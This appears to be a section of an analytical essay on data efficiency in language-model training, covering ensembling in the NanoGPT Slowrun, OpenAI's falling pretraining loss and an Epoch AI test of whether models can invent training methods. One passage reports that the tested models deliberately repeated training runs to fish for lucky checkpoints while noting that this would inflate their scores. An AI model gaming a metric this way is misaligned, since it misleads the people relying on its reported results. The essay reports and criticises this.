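Ensembling is also central to the NanoGPT Slowrun, an open contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens, about as much text as a child might hear. The research lab Q Labs reported in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (qlabs.sh, 2026) that an ensemble with 18 billion weights in total had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens. This tenfold gain in data efficiency came within a few weeks of the contest's start, but the ensemble used compute much less efficiently, because it had 180 weights for every token of text.

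Q Labs is one of a few laboratories whose main aim is data efficiency. Another, Flapping Airplanes, launched in early 2026. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is looking for whatever makes people generalise so well. The practical reason given on qlabs.sh is that if compute keeps growing faster than data, data will eventually limit progress. The existence of these companies shows that some researchers expect there to be a better algorithm, but it isn't evidence that they are right. So far, the published data savings come mostly from using familiar techniques much more heavily.

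The results favour the forecasts that do not depend on inherited knowledge, because every network started with random weights. If the fivefold saving holds at every amount of text, as Kim and colleagues expect, their method learns about five times as fast by the definition in the first section. A genome could specify weight decay or ensembling in a few bytes. Weight decay is part of the learning rule and ensembling is part of the architecture, so the experiments support meta-learning and architecture search about equally.

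Even if a tenfold saving in tokens carried over to DeepSeek-V4, the model would still need about 3,800 times as many tokens as a person could read in 20 years of reading full-time. Nobody has shown that the saving would carry over, and methods for getting more from scarce text may help less when text is plentiful.

A tenfold reduction in training data could matter more for in-context learning. The circuits behind it seem to require 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which would fall to 250 to 500 million, about as many as Frank's most literate twenty-year-old has encountered. A young child has encountered far fewer. The calculation also assumes that these circuits form once loss reaches a certain level, but an ensemble might reach that level without forming them. Testing Slowrun models on new tasks in a prompt would show whether the circuits form.

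Rephrasing the training text also helps. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that adding rephrased versions of documents lowered the limit for ensembles by at least 0.12, so rephrasing provides a benefit beyond that of ensembling. Training on text generated by a network of the same kind did not add anything. But if the model that rephrases the text was trained on trillions of tokens, the small corpus contains some of what that model learned from them, which estimates of sample efficiency need to take into account.

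### New skills for a model that is already trained

Another experiment by Kim and colleagues bears on the pretraining forecast. They trained an already pretrained model on more mathematics. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text did better than the standard method did with 73 billion, and they estimate the data saving at 17.5 times.

Four billion tokens is still more than four times what a person could read in those 20 years of reading full-time. The model was learning a broad subject rather than a single skill, and developers don't usually try to use as little text as possible. But a learner in a person's position should not need several lifetimes of reading to improve at mathematics, especially when its first training already included some.

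The pretraining analogy's forecast is much more accurate when the weights stay fixed. The best models now need fewer actions than most people on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. The forecast therefore holds for some kinds of new task learned within a context, but fails for lasting skills learned by changing the weights. Meta-learning also predicts the success within a context, so that result doesn't favour pretraining over it. The failure on lasting skills supports Patel's objection that pretraining has not made up for the evolution that machines never had.

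### Falling loss at OpenAI

In November 2026 OpenAI published a record of how its pretraining has improved. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a modern AI system's intelligence comes from training a network to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly harness it. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure is log-perplexity, which is the same as loss. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, you look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm and average the results:

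log-perplexity = −average of ln(probability of the correct token)

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Turned back into probabilities, these scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a 37 percent chance and the mathematical model 47 percent. A score of 0.69 would be 50 percent.

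*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity scores of OpenAI's released models. The scores fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and have fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

The chart plots loss against date, so it can't show whether the improvement came from a breakthrough in how machines learn. A lower loss could come from more text, better text, a larger model, a better learning rule or any mixture of these. Raschka would like to see the same scores plotted against training compute. Testing the forecasts about sample efficiency would also require plotting the scores against the amount of distinct text.

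*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, offers a plausible and undramatic explanation for a sudden bend in the trend line. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the company fixed its problems, applied the research it had saved up and used compute it already had. The bend would then reflect one company's schedule. gw does not insist on this explanation but thinks any alternative should have to be more convincing.

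Part of the bend could also come from the measurement. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, and the company admits that the sample is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each piece harder to predict, so without a correction, the early models would seem to improve less than they did. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, has since published Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time.

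The older part of OpenAI's record is more useful for comparing the forecasts. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although they are almost three years apart and GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Most of the progress between them came from reinforcement learning and from training models to reason before they answer. Kaplan also stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. So two models can predict text about equally well and still differ greatly in what they can do with an unfamiliar problem. If evolution's contribution resembled pretraining alone, better prediction should have been the main route to better learning, but during that period it wasn't. Since early 2026, prediction and ability have improved together, which fits Pachocki's view better but does not show which caused which.

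### AI systems as designers of training methods

Byrnes's forecast depends on finding the right algorithm, which an AI system could do. This would be a new kind of outer loop, because a language model can read about earlier methods and reason about why an experiment failed, whereas natural selection changes genomes at random and keeps what works.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, which people had recently invented. In that method, used after pretraining, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

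Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's improvement. By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of it, but its version made training much slower. The figure falls to 15 percent when running times are equal and the gain from rerunning experiments is excluded. Even that gain seems to have come from combining existing methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

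Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. They recorded in their working notes that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 wrote that it was doing so "purely to fish for better checkpoints". This is a serious fault in an outer loop, because a search that keeps lucky runs selects for luck instead of better designs. In Li and Talwalkar's experiments, random seeds alone changed the results by more than the difference between two search methods. Natural selection is partly protected from this problem because a gene that was merely lucky in one generation is tested again in the next.

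Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training, but neither solved the problem. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, while Fable 5.1 tried the method and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also failed to match the original, even when the researchers gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that models struggle both to come up with ideas and to carry them out.

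This is one test of one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. The test also measured improvement for a given running time, not a given amount of data. Still, the result is evidence against any forecast that AI systems could already have found a human-like learning algorithm by themselves. Oh and colleagues' system discovered a learning rule, which shows that machines can do part of this work, but people designed the search and specified exactly what it should improve.

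Improving data efficiency may suit AI designers better than the Epoch test did. Owen and Bye note that models can already work towards a defined measure over many experiments, and the Slowrun provides such a measure. Patel and Han relay a similar point from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, that automated researchers could try many changes to training data and keep the ones that work. Gains found this way would need checking on new text and with new random seeds. To support the meta-learning forecast, they would also have to appear in tasks other than predicting text.
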